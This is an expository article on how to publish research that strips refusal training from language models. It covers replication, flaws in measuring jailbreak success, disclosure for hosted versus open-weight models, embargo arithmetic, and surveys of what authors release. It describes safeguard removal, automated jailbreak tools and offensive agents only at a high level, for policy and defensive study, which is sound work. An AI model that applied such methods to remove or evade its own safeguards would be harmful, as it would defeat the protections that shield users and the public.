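# Publishing methods that remove AI safeguards: replication, misuse and controlled access

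## What these papers publish and what replication needs

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Researchers have published many papers showing that people can undo this training. Other scientists can check such a paper only if it describes the work in enough detail to repeat, but the same detail can help someone who wants to remove the refusals and misuse the model. How much to publish, and to whom, is therefore a policy question as well as a scientific one. The answer depends largely on who holds the model and which details scientists use when they check the work.

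### Safeguards and who controls them

A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI model from giving harmful help. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, sorts safeguards by the stage at which they act. During training, developers can remove dangerous material from the data or teach the model to refuse. In a finished product, filters can block users' requests or the model's responses. After release, the company can monitor how people use the product. Every safeguard has weaknesses, so developers combine several.

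A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer what it should refuse, without changing the model. Safeguard removal changes the model, usually by training it further, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests and users don't need special wording. Researchers measure success in much the same way for both, so lessons about measuring jailbreaks also apply to safeguard removal.

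A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use these closed models only through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

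A company that hosts its model can filter traffic, identify its customers and close accounts, but it can do none of this for copies that people download and run themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can switch off a separate filter. That leaves the safeguards trained into the weights, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) judge in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that users can easily remove most, if not all, of those. Researchers have also removed safeguards from hosted models that companies let customers train further, but in those cases the company can still withdraw the service.

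Well-meaning researchers work on removing safeguards partly because developers' claims need testing. Casper and colleagues contrast the durability that inventors of tamper-resistant models report with the much weaker results that outside testers get. Researchers also need attacks to learn which defences deserve more work, because they can't measure resistance to tampering without tampering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research in which taking harmful material out of the training data resisted tampering more than ten times as well as defences added later.

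The remaining reason is to inform decisions about release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release that year. The researchers reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model was still less capable overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk threshold. It did slightly better in biology than rival open-weight models, which had not been altered in the same way. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

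### What a paper can release

Replication means that independent researchers repeat a study to see whether its result holds. They work from the paper's text and its artifacts, which are anything else released with it, such as code, data, prompts or model weights. The concern is that publishing this material could also provide uplift, which is the ability to do harm that a piece of information gives someone beyond what they already had. A paper on safeguard removal can disclose its method at any of several levels of detail.

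| Level of detail | What a replicator gains | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | A claim to test, but no way to repeat the test | Knowledge that an attempt can succeed |
| General class of method | A starting point; a failed attempt proves little, since it may differ from the original | A direction to search in |
| Full method | The steps, with gaps to fill by guesswork | Less design work, though skill, data and computing power remain hurdles |
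| Settings and data | A close repeat, so that a failure counts against the paper | Less trial and error, and no need to collect data |
| Code | An exact rerun, and the chance to find mistakes or change one thing at a time | A substitute for much of the skill |
| Altered weights | A direct check of the reported refusal rate | The finished product |

The values in the two columns do not rise together. Replicators gain most from code, and work by Qi and colleagues shows why. They retested two published safeguards designed to survive further training. Because the inventors had released their models and code, Qi's team could rerun the original tests almost unchanged. For one safeguard, they reproduced the published result with random variation switched off. When they switched it on and ran the test five times, the worst run under some conditions left the protected model about as harmful as the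 unprotected original. If Qi's team had worked from a prose description, the inventors could have blamed this result on a faulty copy of the safeguard.

Altered weights help misusers more than replicators. A misuser can use them with very little skill and without knowing the method. A replicator can prompt the altered model and confirm the refusal rate, but cannot tell from its answers whether the paper's method produced the model. Wallace and colleagues withheld their altered weights but published a high-level description of their approach, arguing that the risk of informing adversaries did not outweigh the benefits of openness.

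Uplift also depends on what is already available. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models have been modified specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who only wants a chatbot without refusals can download one, and learns little that is useful from a paper that names the general class of method. A full recipe for defeating a safeguard that has so far held could provide more uplift, at least until independent rediscovery, when a second party finds the same method or flaw without learning it from the first. A separate body of theory addresses whether withholding the recipe reduces harm on balance.

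Different readers can also get different levels of detail. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends deciding separately what to tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. Staged access gives one group after another access to a model or the details of a method, each under stated conditions. A trusted-researcher program gives vetted researchers models or information that the public does not get. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled interface that limits what they can see and do, so a skeptic could test an altered model's responses without having its weights.

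### Checking a fall from 95% to 5%

Suppose researchers alter an open-weight model and report in a paper that its refusals of harmful questions fell from 95% to 5%. What would a skeptic need in order to believe this?

To replicate a result, researchers need at least the exact version of the model and the settings under which it ran. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of their own company's model and warned that their numbers were not exactly comparable with those published for the released version.

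The test questions can also be flawed. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 questions in one popular set asked for bomb-making instructions, so the set partly measures one topic repeatedly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden questions about political activities in another set. Answering would clearly have broken the company's policy in only one case and was plainly acceptable in two, so a model that answers such questions has not necessarily lost a safeguard.

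The scoring rule can distort the result more than anything else. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of jailbreaks in several ways. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when an AI judge also rated how specific and convincing each response was. Nobody had validated that judge against human labels, but the team read the final responses from one model and found that 31 of 50 merely restated the question, which leaves little doubt that 96% is far too high. Two years earlier, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also finds that the choice of scoring method can change a study's conclusions.

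Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let α be the true share of questions on which the model gives harmful help. The share that a paper will report, on average, is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the fraction of real successes that the scorer recognises and FPR is the fraction of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the invented paper used a scorer that recognises every real success and also passes nine in ten empty answers. If the altered model really helps half the time, the scorer reports 1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. So a "5% refusal rate" is compatible with a model that gives useful answers to only half the questions. This is a realistic worry, because Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past a model's training tend to make it less capable as well, and the same could happen to a clumsily altered model.

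Replication also needs a baseline, which is the unaltered model's refusal rate on the same questions under the same scoring rule. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four unaltered open-weight models on plainly worded harmful questions. Three refused between 92% and 95% of them and the fourth refused 38%, so a final rate of 5% would be a much smaller change for the fourth. Harmless questions are needed for comparison too. When Zhang's team sent the questions in a disguised format, one model refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, so it was no longer distinguishing between them. The team therefore reports the difference between the two refusal rates. If a model at first refused 95% of harmful questions and 10% of harmless ones, the paper should report how that 85-point gap changed after the safeguards were removed.

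The last factor is the number of runs. If the test had 100 questions, 5 refusals fit a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. That uncertainty is worth reporting but cannot explain a fall of 90 points. The number of attempts per question might explain part of it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts give about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues asked an unaltered model 50 harmful questions in their original wording. When they asked each question once, the model failed on none of them under either the loose or the strict rule. When they asked each question 100 times, it failed on all 50 under the loose rule and on half under the strict one. Asking the original model once and the altered model many times, and keeping the worst answer, will therefore show a large drop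 in refusals whatever the alteration did. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with a similar flaw, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% on the best of 392 responses and its rival scored 31% on a single response.

Hardly anything on this list shows how to alter a model. Authors can publish the model version, the scoring rule, the baseline and the number of runs without revealing the method. The test questions are sometimes sensitive, for instance when they contain details about weapons, but authors can choose others. Souly and colleagues picked questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that researchers could publish a model's responses without creating a new hazard.

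In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) publish the scoring rubric and the scorer's measured error rates, withhold the attack prompts and code, and reserve the full record for authorised reviewers. They also withhold some of the scorer's inner workings, partly so that developers cannot train their models specifically to do well on the benchmark. As a result, outsiders cannot rerun the scoring exactly.

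Without the method, a skeptic still cannot confirm that the reported alteration caused the drop. Someone has to repeat the alteration to check this, though it need not be the general public. Papers also often omit harmless details for reasons unrelated to safety. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the released code.

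Official guidance is still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to specify the test items, prompts and scoring in a protocol and to check automated scoring against human judgement, but it excludes safeguard testing.

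### Models that a company can fix, and models it cannot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, or release a safer replacement and hope people switch to it. The UK AI Security Institute recommends both, but neither step changes the copies people already have.

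Coordinated disclosure is worthwhile for a hosted model because the developer can change the model or its filters before the details come out. The researcher tells the developer about the flaw first and publishes after an agreed period, called an embargo. The fix may not last, since attackers keep finding new routes, but it makes the published method much less useful to misusers. It also makes the method somewhat less useful for replication, because researchers can no longer test the version in the paper unless the developer keeps it available.

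The original weights of an open-weight model stay available, so years later a replicator can repeat the experiment on exactly the same weights and a misuser can apply the method to them. The developer can use an early warning to protect its next model, but an embargo of any length does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

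## Theory: when withholding a method reduces harm

Even when no fix is possible, an embargo can keep a method from people who would misuse it. This is worth doing if the method would help them a lot, they would not soon find it anyway, and researchers and developers can manage without it for a while.

Security experts disagreed about secrecy long before AI researchers did. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) contrasts the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the Second World War slogan that loose lips sink ships. Swire explains the difference by what each group learns from outsiders when it discloses information. Programmers who publish their code hear about its mistakes and fix them, and could hardly have kept the mistakes secret anyway. An army that publishes a map of its minefields learns almost nothing in return. A method for removing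 AI safeguards resembles the code in some ways and the map in others.

### The case for openness and the case for prudence

AI researchers mostly adopted the programmers' view. Participants in a February 2017 workshop in Oxford on malicious uses of AI began to question it, and the workshop's report, published a year later, listed alternatives as research questions. Reviewers could assess the risks of certain papers before publication. Companies could sell a capability as a central service and keep the code private. Organisations with good security could share some results only with one another. AI researchers could also borrow rules from other fields that handle dangerous knowledge, such as biotechnology. The report also included a warning that companies might use the danger of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Some participants thought concentrated power was the biggest threat,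 and a central service gives its owner more power.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found the same conflict within the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. One of its principles calls for restricting publication when misuse is very likely and endangers public health or safety, but another calls for AI research to remain open and accessible to all.

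Their case for openness is that it spreads the benefits of research widely and lets scientists build on one another's work, while restriction could leave control over AI with a few wealthy research groups and nations. Their case for prudence is that some misuse could be catastrophic, that even a delay may give people time to build defences, and that a field which expects more dangerous systems should work out its rules before those systems arrive. They also note that AI research was never fully open. Few laboratories published the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

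Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most of the disagreement comes from differing beliefs rather than differing values. People disagree about how large the risks are on each side, whether restriction works, and whether future systems will need it. The last dispute has narrowed since 2019. Casper and colleagues point out that developers of closed models now report that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds.

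Whether restriction works is much less settled. A companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), lists reasons to doubt it. Someone can combine two harmless papers into something dangerous, and a group that ignores an agreement to withhold methods gains an advantage over those who keep it. Ovadya and Whittlestone respond that restriction can be useful even if it is temporary. They describe an "access ratchet", in which a capability moves from a theoretical possibility to an easy tool with proven value to criminals, and rarely moves back. Slowing that movement may be enough if defenders use the time.

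### What a paper gives attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the most detailed account of what determines whether restriction works. They ask whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people who defend against misuse. They leave out accidents and benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper can fail their test and still be worth publishing.

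Publishing a method adds little to misuse if attackers would have acquired it anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or get it from other attackers, so a few skilled people can supply many unskilled ones.

Attackers must also come across the paper, understand it and be able to use it, which may take money, equipment and skills that the paper does not supply. Research on defence can help them too, since a description of a detection system shows what to evade.

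Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For safeguard removal, a state agency with its own AI researchers is probably above the zone, and somebody who has never run a model is below it, at least if the paper contains only prose. A competent programmer with no research experience is inside it. Each part of a publication has its own zone. A new insight matters most to people who could almost have had it themselves, while code extends the zone to people with less skill. Model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

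Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They reject the common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group relied on that argument, everybody would publish. Their approach is right for a conference, a funder or a journal, whose rules bind many authors at once. It is less convincing for a lone author whose rivals have not agreed to withhold their work, because withholding the method may then achieve very little.

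Defenders can gain from a paper by learning something they can build on or by learning that a problem exists, but they gain nothing if they already knew it. A paper that breaks a safeguard its inventors believed durable alerts developers to a new problem. A paper showing only that further training can remove safeguards in general does not, because developers have known this for years. The benefit of a warning then depends on how many people start work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. A solution may be impossible if the weakness is part of the system's basic design, and an excellent one may still fail if millions of people have to install it.

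*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes assessing open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what existing tools and closed models already pose. This is the same idea as uplift, applied to models instead of papers. Writers on misuse often skip this comparison, and six of the seven studies that the paper examined left the analysis incomplete. But a strict comparison with what already exists makes every small step look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. Shevlane and Dafoe had the same worry about single papers and recommend assessing a whole line of research, including the improvements that others are likely to make. That seems right for an institution setting policy on safeguard removal, but an editor judging a particular paper still has to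 know what it adds.

### Does the comparison with software hold?

Much of the early debate about publishing AI research borrowed its arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that disclosure often makes software safer, but they attribute this to some unusual properties of software. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks by writing a patch, which removes the flaw completely and which many computers install automatically. New flaws also turn up constantly and are easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find a given one without help.

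Other fields lack some or all of these properties. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Some viruses have no vaccine. Learning how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium brings a country closer to having a bomb but does not help it build better shelters.

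Shevlane and Dafoe place much of AI closer to locks than to software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. The builders of Grover, a model designed to write fake news for research, saw something similar. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could first train on many of them. Detecting a cloned voice could also mean monitoring private calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, but they argue from examples and have no data on the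 size of that fraction.

How well this argument fits safeguard removal depends on whether anyone can apply a technical fix. The fit seems poor at first because the weakness is in a model rather than a social habit, so such a fix is at least conceivable.

Companies can usually fix a jailbreak in a hosted model once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, though Google maintains that such fixes take long-term effort. The fix reaches every user at once, as it does when a flaw in a website is fixed. This is close to the most favourable case for disclosure in Shevlane and Dafoe's account, so coordinated disclosure, as practised in software, suits hosted models fairly well.

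Software is easier to defend when a fix works and users install it, but open-weight models do badly on both points. A fix may not work, since Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Defenders can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Adoption is a worse problem than in the master-key case, where the building's owner wants better locks, because the person who would have to install the fix on an open-weight model is the one who wants the safeguards gone.

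So Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about the software comparison hold for open-weight models, though for a different reason from the one they gave. This does not mean that authors should withhold every method that works on such models. Altered copies are already in circulation, which limits how much another paper would help misusers. Defenders also learn something for their next model, and Casper and colleagues consider openness about methods and evaluations essential to managing the risks. There are also defences outside the model. Hosting platforms can remove altered copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual misusers but not to determined ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research on tracing harmful models in circulation because prevention alone is not enough once weights are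 public.

The hard case is a new method that defeats a previously unbroken safeguard on a model anyone can download. Withholding the method could help, but it is unclear for how long.

### An illustration: how long a secret protects

The following model is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the works above. Suppose that authors withhold a method for T months. Misusers do not have it at the start, and they find it at a constant rate r, so that the chance of their finding it in the next day is the same on every day that they still lack it. The chance that they still lack it after t months is e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole period gives the expected time for which the method stays out of their hands:

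∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

If a method is withheld for 12 months and misusers have a 6% chance of finding it in that time, then e^(−12r) = 0.94, which makes r about 0.00516 per month. The expected protection is 0.06/0.00516, or about 11.6 months. If misusers instead have an even chance of finding it each month (a half-life of one month), r is about 0.693 and the expected protection is only about 1.4 months. A longer embargo would hardly help, because expected protection can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.4 months here. These rates are only examples of slow and fast rediscovery, and records of actual rediscovery are needed to show which is closer to the truth.

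Secrecy also has a cost. Defenders and replicators go without the detail for the full T months, even if misusers find it in the first week. Controlled access can reduce this loss by giving the detail to some of them. Let u be the harm avoided in each month that misusers lack the method, which grows with uplift. Let c be the value that defenders and replicators would lose in each month if none of them had it, measured in the same units, and let s be the share of that value that controlled access preserves. Withholding is worthwhile if

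u × (1 − e^(−rT))/r > c × (1 − s) × T.

The table shows how large u must be, as a multiple of c, before it makes sense to withhold a method for 12 months.

| Chance that misusers find the method | Expected protection | No controlled access | Access preserves 50% | Access preserves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% in a year | 11.6 months | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% in six months | 6.5 months | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
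| 50% in one month | 1.4 months | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

Suppose that u is three times c, and measure both harm and lost value in units of c. If rediscovery is slow, withholding the method for a year avoids 34.9 units of harm and loses 12 units of value, so the authors should withhold it even without an access program. With a half-life of one month, withholding avoids only 4.3 units of harm and still loses 12 units of value, so they should publish. If an access program preserves 80% of the value, the loss falls to 2.4 units and withholding is worthwhile again.

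Low uplift can outweigh the other factors. If misusers can already download an altered copy of the same model, u might be a tenth of c. Withholding then avoids less than 1.2 units of harm even with slow rediscovery, but loses 2.4 units even with the access program, so the authors should publish.

Authors can also choose an embargo shorter than a year. After t months, another month of secrecy helps only if misusers still lack the method, and the chance of that is e^(−rt). Publishing therefore becomes the better choice once u × e^(−rt) has fallen to c × (1 − s). If u is three times c, the half-life is one month and there is no controlled access, this happens after about seven weeks. An embargo of that length produces a small net benefit of 1.3 units, whereas a full year produces a net loss of 7.7. When rediscovery is fast, a short embargo gives most of the available protection and avoids most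 of the harm that a long one causes by delaying publication.

For a hosted model, the reason to withhold a method usually ends once the company blocks it, because u then drops to nearly zero. An open-weight model has no such cutoff. Its u falls only gradually, as people move to newer models or as defences outside the model improve, so the case for secrecy can last much longer.

Authors could also use one of the release options Ovadya and Whittlestone list, which is to wait for a particular event, such as another group publicising the same technique. If authors could see every rediscovery immediately, they would publish at that moment, and the drawbacks of secrecy would end when its protection did. The decision would then no longer depend on the rediscovery rate, only on how u compares with c × (1 − s). In practice, authors can watch for published rediscoveries, but misusers who find a method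 have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Where the illustration goes wrong

The rate of rediscovery varies, and a related paper or a better tool can suddenly make a method much easier to find. In May 2026, software maintainers discussed one such change, the use of language models to find software flaws, in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). One contributor argued that an embargo may have no benefit when others can find the same flaw with the same tool, and that an attacker might be exploiting the flaw while maintainers keep it secret. In the same thread, Bagnall (2026) quoted Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who was seeing independent groups report the same flaw before its embargo had ended. These reports concern software and may not apply to safeguard removal. But AI tools can also search for ways round a safeguard, so a rediscovery rate taken from older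 records could easily be too low.

Authors will not know the rate of rediscovery either, so they should calculate the expected protection at each plausible rate and then average the results. Suppose they think slow rediscovery (6% in a year) and fast rediscovery (a half-life of one month) are equally likely. The expected protection over a year is 11.6 months in the slow case and 1.4 months in the fast case, which averages to about 6.5 months. If they averaged the two rates first, they would get only 2.8 months.

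The formula also assumes that once one misuser finds the method, all of them have it. This is roughly right if a criminal finds the method and posts it on a forum, but not if an intelligence agency finds it and tells nobody, since ordinary fraudsters are then no better off than before. When the first finders keep the method to themselves, the formula underestimates how much harm withholding it prevents. Shevlane and Dafoe make a related point when they advise looking at the whole population of wrongdoers instead of only the most capable ones.

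It also ignores leaks, which is an error in the opposite direction. Leaks add to the rediscovery rate, and controlled access makes them more likely because more people hold the secret. In the case with slow rediscovery and u at three times c, keeping the method entirely secret for a year gives a net benefit of 22.9 units. If giving 20 outside researchers access preserves 80% of the method's value, and each of them has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month, the net benefit rises to about 28.7. If the chance is 1%, the net benefit is only about 10.9, because the expected protection is 4.4 months instead of the 11.6 expected under full secrecy. The access program is then worse than full secrecy. A program's security therefore matters as much as its reach, and admitting a few people who would make good use of the method may be better than admitting many.

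The rate to use also depends on who is deciding. Suppose that misusers alone would have a 6% chance of finding a method within a year, but that other researchers are likely to publish it, with a half-life of one month. An institution that can bind all of those researchers should use only the misusers' rate, and can expect over 11 months of protection from a year's embargo. An author acting alone should add the two rates together, and can expect about 1.4 months. The difference is the extra protection that a common rule could provide over individual restraint, and it quantifies Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the "someone else will publish" argument.

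Finally, authors who withhold a method usually still announce that they have one. News that something is possible leads people to try it who would not have thought of it, a danger Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. Shevlane and Dafoe add that even a paper without code often prompts further work that makes the method easier to apply. The r in the formula should therefore be the rate of rediscovery after the announcement. If the announcement raises the yearly chance of rediscovery from 6% to 75% (a half-life of six months), a year's embargo gives 6.5 months of protection instead of 11.6. Authors can avoid this only by saying nothing in public, but then other scientists have no claim to check and users are not warned that the safeguard has failed.

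## Surveys: what authors release and withhold

Authors who withhold a method need some idea of how much it would help someone do harm, how soon others will find it, and what researchers trying to replicate the work lose. They seldom discuss any of this in print. The best count of such discussions comes from a field close to safeguard removal, AI agents that break into computer systems. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) reviews 54 papers that each introduced such an agent. Authors explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision to go ahead in only four of them.

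### Fifty-four papers on offensive agents

An offensive agent is a language model that chooses the steps of an attack and uses tools to carry them out. Researchers mostly build these agents for penetration testing, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weak points. Anyone who obtains the code can use it to attack somebody else's system, so the authors face much the same choice about what to release as people who publish on safeguard removal.

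Happe and Cito first searched Scopus, a database of mainly peer-reviewed research, and kept 35 of 215 candidate papers. Because much of the field appears only as preprints, they then looked through later work that cites two early, much-cited papers. This gave 186 more candidates, of which they kept 19, all on the preprint server arXiv. They included only papers from 2023 or later that present a working agent and report results from running it. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits.

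Happe and Cito's survey codes each of the 54 papers on eleven points, such as whether the authors mention misuse, consulted an ethics board or released their code. The points come from the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of ethical principles for computer research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe coded all the papers and discussed the hard cases with Cito. Two language models also coded them, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement. No second person coded the papers independently, and Happe and Cito co-wrote five of them. The coding covers only what the papers report, so it misses any precautions the authors took but didn't mention.

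| What the authors did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published the code | 21 | 39% |
| Kept the code but printed attack prompts | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or restricted the code, giving security as the reason | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

Happe and Cito count the first two rows as releasing and the last two as withholding, which gives a split of 27 to 27. But most of the withholding teams said nothing on the matter, and only four teams gave security as a reason for withholding their code or restricting access to it.

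Of the 35 peer-reviewed papers, 14 (40%) came with code or prompts, compared with 13 of the 19 papers found only on arXiv (68%). With so few papers, the difference could be chance. It also doesn't show that peer review makes authors more careful, because all four teams that cited security as a reason for withholding material had posted their papers only on arXiv. The other 21 peer-reviewed papers had no statement about availability, and neither did 2 of the arXiv-only papers.

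Happe and Cito call a countermeasure against misuse concrete if a paper's authors reported a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to the company concerned, restricted access to their code, or gave defenders advice specific to language-model attackers. Four of the 27 releasing papers and four of the 27 withholding papers contain one. The four in the withholding group are the papers whose authors withheld on purpose, and none of them adds another concrete measure. If general security advice also counts, the totals rise to 11 releasing papers and 7 withholding papers.

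In the withholding group, 44% of papers mention misuse, compared with 70% in the releasing group. This doesn't show that secrecy makes authors careless, because most papers in the withholding group never mention availability, and their authors may not have thought about misuse at all. The finding still weakens the case for withholding, since secrecy does most good when defenders use the time it gains, and these papers give defenders very little to work with.

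Across the whole set, authors acknowledge possible misuse in 57% of the papers but report a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. In 91%, they describe how they protected their own laboratory from the agent. Happe and Cito partly excuse the lack of countermeasures because nearly all the agents use well-known attacks, so ordinary security measures would help against them.

No comparable count seems to exist for papers on safeguard removal. A much larger review, *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), covers all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, but its coders recorded whether authors discussed ethics or mentioned disclosing flaws, not what they released. Happe and Cito's percentages probably don't apply to safeguard-removal papers, because an offensive agent's code is already the usable tool, while researchers who remove safeguards can publish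 their code and still withhold the altered weights.

### How individual authors draw the line

*Ablating Safety* (2026) studies the removal of refusals from models used in authorised security work. Its authors planned to release their code, cleaned training and test data, and redacted outputs, but not the altered models, the smaller add-on files that hold the alteration, or the unredacted answers to requests outside the authorised work. This gives replicators most of what they need. But someone with the code, the data and enough computing power could probably recreate the altered models, so withholding them mainly stops people who lack skill or hardware.

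Withholding prompts can protect even less, depending on what else is released. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three commercial models in conversations of up to ten rounds, using another language model to write the attacks. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley released the evaluation code and scoring records but withheld the attack prompts because their exact wording could help misusers without helping research much. Researchers can request the full material.

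Owiredu-Ashley withholds the prompts but lists the attacking model, trained specifically not to refuse to write attacks, among the released infrastructure. Withholding the prompts therefore does little to stop misuse by anyone who has that model, but it hinders replication, because Owiredu-Ashley ran each combination of model and task only once, and new prompts could easily give a different result.

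Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, publishing their tool's code and a library of prompt templates. The tool combines known jailbreaks to get past several layers of safeguards at once. They argue that defenders need to see which patterns get through current filters. They replaced the harmful request in each template with a placeholder and describe the library as "desensitized".

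This removes very little, because misusers already know what they want to ask and lacked the template. The team put the models' raw responses in an encrypted archive and gave the password only to reviewers, because the responses may be offensive or open to misuse. Other readers can run the attack but can't check whether its reported successes contain any real help, and high success rates in this field have often included empty answers. The library may well help companies that host models improve their filters, but it does little for open-weight models.

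Authors also disagree about how much familiar material adds to misuse. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a study of using LLMs to find flaws in website software, argues for publishing its prompts because they use well-known structures and keywords, so attackers gain little and developers can use them for defence. *MechAudit-40* (2026) brings 40 attack methods into one framework, and its authors worry that the collection makes attacks easier to reproduce even though each method was already public. They divided their release so that others could verify the measurements without receiving ready-made attacks. Both positions are reasonable, since a few simple prompts save an attacker almost no work but a tested collection of 40 methods could save weeks.

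### Checking evidence that stays private

Schwarz (2025) divided the material more formally in *Unvalidated Trust*, which covers 41 ways that systems built on language models can go wrong by trusting input they should have checked. A public set contains the test protocol, the scoring rules, summary figures and prompts with the sensitive parts removed. A restricted set contains the full transcripts, which Schwarz shares with peer reviewers in confidence and with the affected companies. Schwarz also offers these recipients a cryptographic commitment to the restricted set, so auditors can confirm that everyone received the same unmodified data.

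A commitment lets an author fix the content of a file without showing it to anyone. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

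Let m be the withheld archive and r a long random number that the author keeps secret. Before publication, the author joins the two together, computes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function, and prints c in the paper. If a dispute arises years later, the author gives m and r to a checker, who repeats the calculation. If the result equals the printed c, the archive is the one that existed when the paper came out.

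The random number r prevents anyone from finding the withheld detail by guessing. Suppose the detail is one of a million possible settings. If the author had computed the published fingerprint from the setting alone, anyone could compute all million fingerprints in moments and see which one matched. Including r makes this infeasible because a guesser would have to get r right too.

The fingerprint must also be long enough that a dishonest author cannot prepare two archives with the same fingerprint, show one to reviewers and produce the other later. Finding such a pair takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for a fingerprint of n bits, so a full SHA-256 fingerprint is safe. *Ablating Safety* prints fingerprints of 12 characters, or 48 bits, for its data files. These are long enough to tell versions of a file apart, but they would be weak commitments, because an ordinary computer can quickly make the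 roughly 17 million attempts needed to find a matching pair.

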